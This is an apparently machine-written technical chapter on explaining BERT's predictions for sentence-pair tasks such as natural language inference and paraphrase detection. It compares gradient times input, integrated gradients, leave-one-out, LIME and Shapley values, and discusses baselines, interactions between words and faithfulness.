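# Explaining BERT predictions on sentence-pair tasks: attribution methods and their reliability

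## How BERT judges a pair of sentences, and what an explanation of its judgement claims

BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers) is a language model that Google researchers released in October 2018. It converts a text into a row of vectors, one for each token (a word or a piece of a word), and a small layer on top converts those vectors into a decision. Devlin, Chang and colleagues trained the model in two stages (*BERT*, 2018). In pre-training, they selected 15% of the tokens in a large collection of books and Wikipedia articles, replaced most of them with a mask token, and trained the model to predict the originals. They also trained it to recognise whether one passage had followed another in its source. Fine-tuning then continues the training on labelled examples of a single task and adjusts all the model's parameters, about 110 million in the smaller version, BERT-base.

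Fine-tuning produces an accurate classifier but not a statement of the rule it applies. Attribution methods try to supply part of that statement by giving each part of the input a number, called an attribution, that measures how much it contributed to the output. Researchers usually show attributions as a heat map, which is the text with high-scoring words in a darker colour. A heat map suits a film review, where the word "dreadful" can almost determine the label by itself. It is less suited to sentence-pair tasks, where the input is two texts and the label depends on how they relate. Two of these tasks account for most of the work on explaining BERT's sentence-pair predictions.

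### Two tasks and their datasets

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails, contradicts or leaves open a second sentence, the hypothesis. The premise "A soccer game with multiple males playing" entails the hypothesis "Some men are playing a sport". This example comes from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), introduced in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015). To build it, crowdworkers read a photo's caption without seeing the photo and wrote three new captions: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. For about a tenth of the pairs, four more people chose a label, making five with the original writer's. At least three of the five labels agreed for 98% of these pairs, but all five agreed for only 58%, so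 many of the labels are majority opinions.

MNLI, the Multi-Genre NLI corpus, follows the same procedure with more varied premises. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, took the premises from ten genres of English, including telephone calls, government reports and fiction. They kept five of the genres out of the training data to test how well models handled unfamiliar text.

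Paraphrase identification is the task of deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. A typical pair, from the question-and-answer site Quora, is "What should I do to avoid sleeping in class?" and "How do I not sleep in a boring class?" (Lan and Xu, 2018, *Neural Network Models for Paraphrase Identification …*). The answer depends on whether "boring" makes a difference. The usual datasets are Quora Question Pairs (QQP) and the much smaller Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus (MRPC). *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) includes both, along with MNLI, in a benchmark of nine English tasks.

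| Dataset | Texts | Training pairs | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | photo captions and new captions | 550,152 | entailment, neutral, contradiction |
| MNLI | ten genres of written and spoken English | 392,702 | entailment, neutral, contradiction |
| QQP | questions from Quora | about 364,000 | same meaning or not (63% not) |
| MRPC | sentences from online news | about 3,700 | same meaning or not (68% same) |

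The labels are roughly balanced in the two NLI corpora but not in the paraphrase sets. On data with MRPC's proportions, a model that called every pair a paraphrase would be right about 68% of the time. Researchers therefore report the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, alongside accuracy. In the 2018 tests by Devlin and colleagues, BERT-base reached 84.6% accuracy on MNLI genres seen in training and 83.4% on unseen genres, with F1 scores of 71.2 on QQP and 88.9 on MRPC.

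*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) added human explanations to SNLI. Annotators were asked to highlight the words they considered essential to the label and then write a one-sentence explanation. They had to highlight at least one word in each sentence for a contradiction and at least one word in the premise for an entailment. For a neutral pair, they could highlight words only in the hypothesis. Researchers later used such highlights to evaluate attributions.

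### One pair through BERT-base

The running example is a made-up pair in the style of SNLI. The premise is "A man is playing a guitar", the hypothesis is "A man is playing a banjo", and the label is contradiction. Both sentences could be true of two different men, but SNLI avoids most such doubts by having both sentences describe the same scene. Bowman and colleagues give the example of two sentences, one about a boat sinking in the Pacific and the other about a boat sinking in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other if they describe the same boat, and are unrelated otherwise.

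BERT reads both sentences in a single input, which consists of a classification token (CLS), the premise, a separator token (SEP), the hypothesis and a second SEP. BERT has a vocabulary of about 30,000 entries and splits rarer words into pieces. If every word of the running pair is in the vocabulary, the input has 15 tokens, six from each sentence plus the three special tokens.

Each token starts as the sum of three vectors of 768 numbers, one for the word piece, one for its position in the input, and one for its segment, meaning the first or second sentence. The model learns all three in training. The two occurrences of "man", one in each sentence, therefore have the same word-piece vector and initially differ only in their position and segment vectors.

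The 15 vectors then pass through 12 layers. Every layer has 12 attention heads, and each head works as follows. From the vector at position *i* it computes a query *q*ᵢ, a key *k*ᵢ and a value *v*ᵢ, each with 64 numbers. The attention weight from position *i* to position *j* depends on how well the query at *i* matches the key at *j*:

α(*i*, *j*) = exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / 8) / Σₘ exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ₘ / 8)

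Dividing by 8, the square root of 64, keeps the products in a moderate range. The weights from one position are positive and add up to 1. The head's output at position *i* is the weighted sum of the values, Σⱼ α(*i*, *j*) *v*ⱼ. The position of "banjo" can therefore take in information from the position of "guitar", and vice versa, from the first layer on. One pass over the running pair produces 144 tables of attention weights, each 15 by 15.

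Residual connections and layer normalisation, two further operations in each layer, cause difficulties for attribution methods. The residual connection adds the joined outputs of the 12 attention heads to the layer's input vector, so the result includes both. Layer normalisation then subtracts the mean of the vector's 768 numbers from each of them, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Because the divisor depends on the whole vector, the size of one token's contribution depends on everything else added at the same position. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately, with its own residual connection and normalisation.

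After the twelfth layer, the model classifies the pair using only the vector at the CLS position. A matrix with one row per label, 3 by 768 for NLI, turns this vector into three raw scores, the logits, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. If the logits for entailment, neutral and contradiction were 0, 1 and 4, contradiction would get a probability of about 94%. The matrix is the only part that fine-tuning adds. According to Devlin and colleagues, the CLS vector is not a meaningful summary of the input before fine-tuning, so an explanation applies to one fine-tuned model, not to BERT in general.

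A model that reads both sentences in one input, as here, is a joint encoder. A Siamese encoder runs each sentence through BERT separately and compares the two resulting vectors, *u* and *v*. Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, introduced the best-known one, which classifies a pair from *u*, *v* and the differences |*u* − *v*|. Finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences takes a joint encoder almost 50 million passes and about 65 hours, while a Siamese encoder needs 10,000 passes and about 5 seconds. However, a Siamese encoder cannot compare the sentences word by word. When Reimers and Gurevych tested both types on arguments about a topic absent from training, the Siamese version scored about 7 points lower in rank correlation with human ratings. The difference also affects explanations, because "guitar" and "banjo" interact only in the final comparison in a Siamese encoder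 but can interact in any of the 12 layers in a joint encoder.

BERT-type encoders are still in use in 2026. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) recommends them where the input is bounded and the output is a label. *Large-Scale Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis with Reasoning-Infused LLMs* (2026) fine-tunes one of them, ModernBERT, on two texts with a separator between them. In *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer*, Warner, Chaffin and colleagues (2024) kept BERT's input template for ModernBERT but used 22 layers in the base size, and reported a GLUE score of 88.4, against 84.7 for BERT-base. However, *Pretraining and Benchmarking Modern Encoders for Latvian* (2026) found an older design, DeBERTa, more accurate for that language.

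### What a list of important words leaves out

Suppose an attribution method marks "guitar" and "banjo" as the two important words in the running example. This seems right, but neither word determines the label by itself. The label is entailment when both sentences name the same instrument, whether guitar or banjo, and contradiction when they name different ones, in either order.

No set of fixed word scores can reproduce this pattern. Suppose the contradiction score is 1 for a mismatch and 0 for a match, and that it is the sum of a score for the instrument in the premise, a score for the instrument in the hypothesis, and a constant. Together, the two matching pairs contain each instrument once in the premise and once in the hypothesis, and so do the two mismatched pairs. Their totals would therefore have to be equal, but the matching pairs total 0 and the mismatched pairs total 2.

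A method can still hand out scores that add up for one particular pair, for example 0.5 to each instrument. What gets lost is the reason why the scores are high. The missing quantity is an interaction, the effect that two parts of the input have together beyond the sum of their separate effects. For a score *f* and two words,

interaction = *f*(both) − *f*(first only) − *f*(second only) + *f*(neither)

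Take some invented probabilities of contradiction: 0.94 with both instruments present, 0.10 with only "guitar", 0.12 with only "banjo" and 0.08 with neither. The separate effects are 0.02 and 0.04. The two words together raise the probability by 0.86, which leaves 0.80 for the interaction. Nearly all of the prediction lies in the relation between the words. (How to present a model with a sentence that lacks a word is a problem in its own right, and the answer changes the numbers.)

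Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe the assumption behind heat maps in general terms: some parts of the input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent. They report this as a working assumption in the literature and do not endorse it. In the running pair, the words' contributions are not independent. To account for such dependence in sentence pairs, *Explaining Neural Network Predictions on Sentence Pairs via Learning Word-Group Masks* (2021) argues that an explanation should select or drop correlated words from the two sentences together. Earlier methods of the same type treated each word individually.

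### Plausible explanations can be false

An explanation that names the relation between "guitar" and "banjo" may still be wrong about the model. Two fine-tuned models could both label the running pair a contradiction for different reasons. One might compare the instruments, while the other ignores the premise and relies on "banjo", which happened to occur mostly in contradictory hypotheses in its training data. Such shortcuts, surface features that predict the label without determining it, are common. In earlier work cited by Camburu and colleagues, a model with access only to the hypothesis reached 67% accuracy on SNLI. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) shows that paraphrase models trained on the usual datasets confuse flights from New York to Florida with flights from Florida to New York.

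The same explanation, that "guitar" conflicts with "banjo", could be given for both models. Most readers would accept it, and an e-SNLI annotator would very likely highlight the same two words, but it is true only of the first model. One can distinguish the models by changing "guitar" to "banjo" in the premise. The first model should switch to entailment, while the second will stay with contradiction.

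Plausibility is how well an explanation matches the reasons people give, so the explanation is plausible in both cases. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model relied on, and this explanation is faithful only for the first model. A faithful heat map for the second model would mark only "banjo". It would look incomplete to a reader and score worse against human highlights than the unfaithful one.

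Jacovi and Goldberg argued that researchers often confused the two properties, and that this can do harm. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst outcome. They concluded that human opinion of an explanation should play no part in testing its faithfulness, since people who could recognise the model's real reasons would not need the explanation. Correct labels should play no part either. If BERT wrongly called the running pair neutral, a faithful explanation would have to show what led to that error, which a person who knows the right answer is poorly placed to guess.

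Practical usefulness does not show that an explanation reflects the model's reasoning either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking heat maps and make better decisions with them, even though the highlighted words had nothing to do with how the model reached its predictions.

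The same authors warned against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. Any explanation short enough to read leaves out part of the computation, so a critic can always find some input on which the explanation and the model diverge. They proposed asking how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given kind of input, and whether that is enough for the purpose. A method might be dependable on pairs that differ in a single word, like the running example, and much less so on pairs with a long MNLI premise. In 2020 they left open the problem of how to measure degrees of faithfulness.

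## Choosing what to explain and scoring single words

An attribution method divides a quantity among the parts of an input, so a researcher must first choose which quantity to divide, which parts get a share, and what the input looks like without them. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, compared the main families of methods mathematically and concluded that they all depend on such choices. Two heat maps of the same prediction can therefore differ without either containing an error. Sentence pairs add another choice, since a researcher can blank one sentence and keep the other.

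### Logits, probabilities and competing labels

Probability seems the natural quantity to explain because users see it and systems that act on BERT's predictions usually apply a threshold to it, but it saturates near 0 and 1, where large changes in the logits hardly change it. Suppose the logits for entailment and neutral stay at 0 and 1, and removing a word lowers the contradiction logit by 2. If the contradiction logit started at 4, the probability of contradiction falls from 0.94 to 0.67. If it started at 8, the probability falls only from 0.999 to 0.991, and the word looks almost irrelevant.

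Raw logits do not saturate, but a single logit is hard to interpret. If removing a word lowered all three logits by 1, the probabilities would stay the same, yet the word would get a score of 1 for contradiction. A compromise is to explain the log-odds of the predicted label, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is its probability. With two labels, as in paraphrase identification, the log-odds equal the difference between the two logits. With three labels, they compare the predicted label with the other two combined. But log-odds magnify tiny changes in probability near 0 and 1. A rise from 0.0001 to 0.001 counts for slightly more than a rise from 0.5 to 0.9.

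Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, compared the two scales on versions of Qwen3.5 that choose among fixed answers in a single pass. These models are not versions of BERT, but the calculation needs only the probabilities that a model returns. Delaunay computed Shapley-based scores (explained below) with both probabilities and log-odds from the same outputs, so the second set needed no extra passes. Delaunay then removed the highest-scoring words and measured how far the probability of the predicted answer fell. For the smallest model, choosing among the three e-SNLI labels, the average fall was 0.658 with probability scores and 0.664 with log-odds scores. On a yes-or-no version of the task, the order reversed, with an average fall of 0.563 for probability scores and 0.497 for log-odds scores.

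Across four models, log-odds scores did significantly better than probability scores when Delaunay measured the fall in log-odds. The two did not differ significantly when the fall was measured in probability. The first result is weak evidence that log-odds come closer to what the models relied on, because it partly reflects scoring and testing on the same scale. Any method that only queries the model can change scale without extra queries, so it is sensible to compute both scores and check whether the top words change.

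In NLI, contradiction also competes with two other labels, entailment and neutral. The words "man", "is" and "playing" occur in both sentences of the running pair, which suggests that the sentences describe the same scene. These words might raise the logits for both entailment and contradiction and lower the logit for neutral. They would then matter for choosing contradiction over neutral, while "guitar" and "banjo" would matter for choosing contradiction over entailment. A researcher can separate these two comparisons by explaining the difference between two logits. This takes little extra work because integrated gradients and Shapley values are linear, so the attribution for the difference is the difference between the two logits' attributions. Attributions for probabilities can't be derived from logit attributions in this way, because probabilities are not a linear function of the logits.

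When the model is wrong, one can also choose to explain either the predicted label or the correct one. Explaining the predicted label shows what led to the mistake. Potts's *Analysis methods in NLP* gives an example from sentiment classification, in which a small network rated the sentence "No one goes unindicted here, which is probably for the best" as positive, although its label in the dataset was neutral. For the predicted label, integrated gradients gave "best" a score of 0.71 and "probably" −0.29, so the network seems to have reacted to the single word "best".

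### Words, word pieces and special tokens

BERT processes word pieces, so their scores must be combined to give readers a score for each word. With gradient-based methods, the scores of a word's pieces can simply be added, which leaves the total over the whole input unchanged. These methods first produce 768 scores for each token, one for each number in its vector, and adding those scores also preserves the sign and the total. Some heat maps instead use the length of the vector of 768 scores, which loses the distinction between evidence for a label and evidence against it.

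For methods that remove parts of the input, the choice between whole words and word pieces affects the result. If BERT's vocabulary split "banjo" into two pieces, removing one would leave a fragment that the model might read as another word. The Shapley value of the whole word would also generally differ from the sum of its pieces' values, because the pieces depend on each other. Whole words are the better default, since they match the words a reader sees and need fewer passes through the model. The loss of detail appears to be small, because when Delaunay repeated the word-removal tests with word pieces, the results stayed within 0.03 of those for whole words.

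It is harder to decide whether to score the CLS and SEP tokens. They are part of the input, so a complete account of the computation would include them. However, a high score for SEP tells a reader nothing useful, and removing these tokens is unusually damaging because the model classifies the pair from the CLS position and the first SEP marks where the premise ends. Computing their scores but omitting them from the heat map is also unsatisfactory, because the remaining scores no longer add up to the total.

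The best solution for most purposes is to keep the special tokens in the reference input, the input that stands for "no information". Integrated gradients then gives them a score of exactly zero, because they are the same in the reference and the original input. In an example with RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, Potts replaces every ordinary token with the padding token, which normally fills up short inputs, and leaves the classification and separator tokens in place.

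In the same example, preparing the scores for display can change their meaning. Before drawing the heat map, the code subtracts the average score from every token's score and divides the result by the length of the whole list. The adjusted scores always add up to zero, and a word with a small positive attribution can turn negative and look like evidence against the label. This doesn't matter when ranking words, but it can lead to wrong claims about which words opposed the prediction.

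### What counts as an absent word

Every method in this section explicitly or implicitly compares the input with a version that lacks something. There are several ways to produce that version.

| Treatment | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | leaves only real words | shifts later words; often breaks the grammar; does not work with integrated gradients |
| Mask token | keeps every position; familiar to BERT from pre-training | normally absent from fine-tuning data |
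| Padding token | keeps every position; has no meaning of its own | BERT normally hides it from attention |
| Zero vector | simple; works with any gradient method | corresponds to no token in the vocabulary |
| Sampled replacement | gives realistic sentences | needs a second model and several passes per word |

Integrated gradients can't use deletion because it moves gradually from the reference input to the real one, so the two must have the same number of vectors. Zero vectors are a common default for the reference. *Explaining Neural Network Predictions on Sentence Pairs via Learning Word-Group Masks* also multiplies the vectors of absent words by zero. Sarpong and Commey warn that using a zero reference can mix importance with distance from zero, since the method multiplies each gradient by that distance. A token may therefore get a low score just because its vector is close to zero.

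Delaunay compared deleting words with replacing them with a mask placeholder. On e-SNLI, deleting random words lowered the predicted answer's probability by 0.195 on average, while replacing random words with the placeholder lowered it by 0.297, so part of the larger drop must come from the placeholder itself. For words ranked high by Shapley-based scores, the drop was 0.658 with deletion and 0.584 with the placeholder. The gap between high-ranked and random words was therefore 0.463 with deletion but only 0.287 with the placeholder. The models in this test had never seen the placeholder in pre-training, whereas BERT saw its mask token constantly, so the comparison would need to be repeated on BERT before the result could justify avoiding that token.

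Sampled replacement fills the gap with several words that a language model predicts are likely there, and averages the output over them. BERT can supply these words itself, since it was pre-trained to predict masked words. The resulting sentences look natural, but in sentence pairs the method can understate a word's importance. If "violin" or "piano" replaces "banjo", the pair is still a contradiction and "banjo" gets a low score, even if the model relied on the mismatch between instruments. If the language model's input also includes the premise, it may well predict "guitar", which changes the label to entailment. The score for "banjo" then depends on how often each replacement is sampled.

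Sarpong and Commey describe a long-running dispute behind this problem. One side replaces absent parts of the input without regard to the rest, which corresponds to intervening on the model. The other side draws replacements that fit the rest, so that the model never receives an unnatural input. The two procedures agree only if the parts of the input are statistically independent, which they are not in SNLI because the hypothesis writers had read the premise. Intervention is the more direct way to find out what a fine-tuned BERT model relied on, although its unnatural inputs also complicate faithfulness tests that remove words.

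### Blanking one sentence or both

An invented example can show what depends on the reference input and illustrate the scoring methods. Suppose a model gives the running pair a contradiction logit of 4 when both instrument words are present, 1 when only one is, and 0 when neither is. The other words have no effect.

If the reference input blanks both sentences, the quantity to divide is 4 − 0 = 4, and both words can get a share. If it blanks only the hypothesis, "guitar" is already in the reference input, so the quantity is 4 − 1 = 3 and "banjo" gets all of it. If it blanks only the premise, "guitar" gets 3 and "banjo" gets 0. Sarpong and Commey make the same point with the product of two inputs, each equal to 1. Integrated gradients gives each input one half when the reference is (0, 0), but gives everything to the second input when the reference is (1, 0).

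Both kinds of explanation are legitimate. Blanking both sentences gives a general account of the prediction, while blanking only the hypothesis shows which of its words made the difference once the premise was known. However, the two one-sided explanations do not add up to the two-sided one. In the example, their attributions would total 3 + 3 = 6, although the logit rises by only 4.

Blanking only the premise can also reveal that a model ignores it. The shortcut model from the previous section, which ignores the premise and reacts to "banjo", would keep almost the same logit, so there would be almost nothing to divide among the premise words. A heat map over both sentences might not show this as clearly.

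If the reference input replaces both sentences with equally long rows of mask tokens, the two sentences are identical, and a paraphrase model could well score them as a perfect match. The reference input would then represent strong evidence of a paraphrase instead of no information. The model's output on the reference input is worth checking, since this takes only one forward pass.

### Gradient times input

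The gradient of a logit with respect to one number in the input is the rate at which the logit changes as that number changes slightly. A forward pass computes the logit, and a backward pass computes all the gradients at once. Gradient times input multiplies each gradient by the number it belongs to and adds up the products for each token *t*:

score(*t*) = Σⱼ *e*ₜⱼ · ∂*f* / ∂*e*ₜⱼ

Here *f* is the output to explain and *e*ₜⱼ is the *j*-th of the 768 numbers in the token's input vector. The method assumes that the slope stays the same from the actual input to zero, which is true only of a linear model.

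Potts shows how this can fail with a small example from the paper that introduced integrated gradients. The function *M*(*x*) = 1 − max(0, 1 − *x*) rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. The output is 1 at *x* = 2 and 0 at *x* = 0, so the input made a difference, but the gradient at *x* = 2 is zero, and so is the score. Something similar can happen when a researcher explains a confident classifier's probability, because softmax flattens the output near 1.

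For the invented pair, let *a* and *b* be the strengths of "guitar" and "banjo", from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully present). The function *f* = *a* + *b* + 2*ab* gives the required logits of 4, 1, 1 and 0. The gradient with respect to *a* is 1 + 2*b*, which is 3 when both words are present. Gradient times input therefore gives each word 3, and the sum of 6 exceeds the total of 4.

### Integrated gradients

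Integrated gradients replaces the single slope with an average of the slopes at points between the reference input and the actual input. For a sentence pair, it works as follows.

1. Choose a reference input of the same length, for example with mask tokens in place of the words, and take its vectors *e*′.
2. Choose a number of steps *m* and form intermediate inputs *e*′ + (*k*/*m*)(*e* − *e*′) for *k* = 1 to *m*. Each one blends the reference vectors with the real ones.
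3. Run the model forward and backward on every intermediate input and average the gradients.
4. Multiply each average gradient by the difference between the real and the reference number, and add up the products for each token.

In one formula:

score(*t*) = Σⱼ (*e*ₜⱼ − *e*′ₜⱼ) · (1/*m*) Σₖ ∂*f*(*e*′ + (*k*/*m*)(*e* − *e*′)) / ∂*e*ₜⱼ

For Potts's function, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path from the reference of 0 to the input, and 0 over the second half. The average gradient is one half, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the correct score of 1.

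With infinitely many steps, the scores satisfy completeness, meaning they sum to the output minus the output on the reference input. This is because each gradient times a small movement is a small change in the output, and these small changes add up to the whole change. A limited number of steps leaves a gap, and computing it is the standard check. For the invented pair, the exact scores are 2 and 2. Ten steps give 2.1 each, which sums to 4.2 instead of 4, a gap of 0.2. Fifty steps give 2.02 each, a gap of 0.04. A single step gives 3 each, the same as gradient times input.

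Sarpong and Commey put the usual number of steps between 20 and 300. A researcher can raise it until the gap is negligible, perhaps 1% of the total. A small gap shows that the sum is accurate, but completeness cannot show that the right words got the credit. Any smooth path between the two inputs produces scores with the same total, and a badly chosen reference input changes the total, but the scores still add up to it.

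### Variants for discrete text

The intermediate inputs are a problem for text because a vector halfway between the mask token and "banjo" doesn't correspond to any word and did not appear in BERT's training. Discretized integrated gradients replaces the straight line with a path through points close to the vectors of real words. The path to "banjo" might pass near the vectors of related words, with the points adjusted slightly so that each coordinate only increases or only decreases along the way. The method then multiplies the gradient at each point by the change to the next point and adds up the products.

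This keeps the intermediate inputs closer to those the model saw in training, but jumps between words are larger than the steps on a line, so the completeness gap needs more attention. The way the attribution is divided between words also depends on the route, as Sarpong and Commey stress for all methods of this family, and the route depends on which neighbouring words the search picks. In a sentence pair, if "guitar" is one of the neighbours on the way to "banjo", the route also passes close to a matching pair, where the model's output may change sharply.

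Sequential integrated gradients addresses a different problem, which is that the ordinary method introduces all the words gradually and at the same time, so the model mostly receives two half-formed sentences. The sequential version moves one word at a time from the mask token to its real vector and keeps every other word fully present. The premise is therefore always complete while "banjo" is being scored, which seems right for a task about the relation between two sentences.

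The sequential version changes only one word along each route, so by completeness that word's 768 scores must sum to the output on the full pair minus the output with that word masked. Leave-one-out, the next method, computes the same difference from two forward passes. For the invented pair, the sequential version gives 3 and 3. Its whole-token scores differ from those of leave-one-out only by small errors due to the limited number of steps, and it takes far more computation.

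### Leave-one-out

Leave-one-out removes each word in turn and records the fall in the output:

score(*i*) = *f*(all words) − *f*(all words except *i*)

Removing one word at a time needs no access to the model's internals, and each score is easy to interpret as the drop in the logit without that word. In the invented example, removing either "guitar" or "banjo" lowers the logit from 4 to 1, so each word scores 3. The scores sum to 6, although the total is 4, because each word gets full credit for an effect that requires both.

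The opposite error occurs when a pair contains more evidence than the prediction requires. If the hypothesis were "A woman is playing a banjo", it would conflict with the premise twice, once between "man" and "woman" and once between the instruments. Removing either "woman" or "banjo" would leave the other conflict in place, so the output might hardly change and both words could get scores near zero.

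Delaunay measured this weakness by giving models a rule to return a particular answer if either of two code words appeared in the text. When both code words were present, they filled only 71% of the top two places in the leave-one-out rankings. The Shapley-based scores put both words in the top two places in all 28 tests. When the rule required both code words together, leave-one-out also ranked them correctly every time. Leave-one-out is therefore reasonable for finding the words in a single conflict, as in the running pair, but works poorly when a pair has several reasons for the same label.

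### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) creates many variants of the input by removing random sets of words, runs the model on each variant, and fits a simple additive formula to the outputs. Let *zᵢ* be 1 if word *i* is present in a variant and 0 if it is not. LIME then looks for the scores *φᵢ* and the constant *φ*₀ that minimise

Σ π(*z*) · (*f*(*z*) − *φ*₀ − Σᵢ *φᵢzᵢ*)² + penalty

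The sum runs over all variants. The weight π(*z*) is larger for variants that resemble the full input, and the penalty keeps the scores small or sets most of them to zero.

The weights strongly affect the result. The invented pair has only four variants. If they all have the same weight and there is no penalty, the best-fitting scores are 2 and 2. If the full pair has a weight of 1, each variant with one instrument word 0.5, and the variant with neither 0.1, the scores become 2.6 and 2.6. As the weight of the variant with neither approaches zero, the scores approach 3 and 3, the leave-one-out result. LIME can therefore give each instrument word any score between 2 and 3, depending on weights that a heat map does not show.

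The additive formula also fits badly here. With equal weights, it misses all four outputs by 0.5, which suggests that the words do not act independently. The scores alone do not show this, so the fit error is worth reporting alongside them. Redundant evidence is also a problem for LIME. When Delaunay planted three code words, any one of which was enough, they filled 57% of the top three places in the LIME rankings, compared with 64% for leave-one-out and 100% for the Shapley-based scores.

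### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the winnings of a team among its members. Applied to text, they measure what a word adds when it joins a set of words already present, averaged over all orders in which the words could arrive. Let *v*(*S*) be the output when only the words in *S* are present and *d* the number of words. The value for word *i* is

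*φᵢ* = Σ |*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*! · [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

where the sum runs over all sets *S* that do not contain *i*. The fraction is the probability that exactly the words in *S* arrive before word *i*.

In the invented pair, "guitar" and "banjo" can be added in two orders. Adding "guitar" first raises the logit by 1, from 0 to 1. Adding it second raises the logit by 3, from 1 to 4. Its Shapley value is the average of these increases, 2. "Banjo" also has a value of 2, so the two values sum to the total increase of 4.

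The Shapley value is the only way of dividing the total that meets four conditions. The shares sum to the total, interchangeable words get equal shares, words with no effect get nothing, and the shares for a combination of outputs combine in the same way. This is a purely mathematical result that takes *v* as given. Sarpong and Commey emphasise that different definitions of an absent word give different functions *v*, and therefore different Shapley values for the same prediction.

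An exact calculation needs the output for every possible set of words, and the number of sets doubles with each additional word. KernelSHAP avoids this by sampling. It fits the same additive formula as LIME, but without a penalty and with the weight

π(*z*) = (*d* − 1) / (C(*d*, *s*) · *s* · (*d* − *s*))

where *s* is the number of words present and C(*d*, *s*) is the number of different sets of that size. The weights favour sets that are nearly empty or nearly full. With 27 words, a set containing one word has a weight of 0.037, while a set of 13 words has a weight of about seven billionths. For the empty and the full input the weight is infinite, which means in practice that the formula must match the model exactly in these two cases. As a result the scores always sum to the total. If the sample included every set, KernelSHAP would return the exact Shapley values.

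The ranking of the words is still unstable at realistic sample sizes. Delaunay compared rankings from smaller samples with rankings from 1,024 variants, using ten texts, half of them from e-SNLI. On the question with several answer options, the average rank correlations with 128, 256 and 512 variants were 0.67, 0.79 and 0.84 for KernelSHAP, and 0.62, 0.73 and 0.79 for LIME. Ten texts are few, and the ranking from 1,024 variants is itself an estimate. Even so, differences between neighbouring words in the middle of such a ranking are not very reliable.

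### What the single scores hide

Shapley values correct the double counting, but neither the Shapley values (2 and 2) nor the leave-one-out scores (3 and 3) show that the words work together. A second invented model, in which each instrument word adds 2 to the logit regardless of the other, would have logits of 4 with both words, 2 with either alone and 0 with neither. Its Shapley values would also be 2 and 2, although it does not compare the words. A third model, with logits of 4, 1, 1 and −2, adds 3 for each word. Its leave-one-out scores are the same as the original model's, because leave-one-out never uses the logit with both words missing. An explanation that covers the interaction of 2 in the original example needs a score for the pair of words.

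A list of single-word scores from a real model can be equally hard to read. The paper on word-group masks shows an NLI pair about an electric guitar and a banjo in which "man", "banjo", "guitar" and "a" score highest. The list does not show which of these words belong together. The paper also calls the list untrustworthy because "man" and "a" seem irrelevant to the label. This is an objection to the list's plausibility, since the model may have relied on both words.

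### What each method costs

A 30-token sentence pair has 27 tokens to score if CLS and the two SEP tokens stay fixed. The table is for a pair in which every token is a whole word, with typical settings of 50 steps and 512 variants.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Do the scores sum to the total? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1 | 1 | only for a linear model |
| Integrated gradients | 50 | 50 | yes, apart from the step error |
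| Discretized integrated gradients | 50, plus the search for a route | 50 | yes, if the steps are small |
| Sequential integrated gradients | 1,350 | 1,350 | no |
| Leave-one-out | 28 | 0 | no |
| LIME | 512 | 0 | not in general |
| KernelSHAP | 512 | 0 | yes |
| Exact Shapley values | 134,217,728 | 0 | yes |

Integrated gradients needs one more forward pass, on the reference input, for the completeness check. Except for exact Shapley values, these methods take little compute on a model of BERT's size, and most of the passes can run in batches. On the faster of the Qwen-based models, which have between 0.8 and 9 billion parameters, Delaunay obtained an explanation from 512 variants in 1.3 to 3.2 seconds on a single graphics card. Computing time is therefore rarely a good reason to settle for gradient times input when explaining one pair, but it is a good reason when explaining every pair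 in a dataset the size of MNLI.

### Reporting the choices

Sarpong and Commey used their analysis to propose a checklist of ten items that a study should report, though it is not an agreed standard. The first three specify the question: the model and the output, the units that get scores and any processing before display, and the reference input. The next four specify the method: the definition of absence, the route or sampling scheme, the mathematical properties that hold, and the size of the approximation error. The last three concern evidence: whether the scores change when the model's weights are randomised, how they perform in tests of faithfulness or stability, and which known weaknesses apply.

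For the running pair, the first seven checklist items fit into a few lines. The model is BERT-base fine-tuned on SNLI, and the output is the contradiction logit minus the entailment logit. The units are whole words with signed scores. The reference input replaces the words in both sentences with mask tokens and keeps CLS and SEP. The method is integrated gradients along a straight line with 50 steps. It satisfies completeness, with a gap below 1% of the total. For a sentence-pair task, it also helps to report which sentences the reference input blanks and which label the model gives it, since the checklist covers neither.

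Such a record is also necessary for comparing methods. Sarpong and Commey cite an earlier study of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They recommend checking first that two methods explain the same output in the same units, then that they use the same reference input and definition of absence, and then that neither has a large approximation error. Any difference that remains is a real disagreement between the methods. Leave-one-out with deletion, applied to probabilities, and integrated gradients with a zero-vector baseline, applied to logits, would fail the first two checks, so we could learn little about BERT from a low correlation between them.

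## Why attention and depth make attribution hard, and the methods that respond

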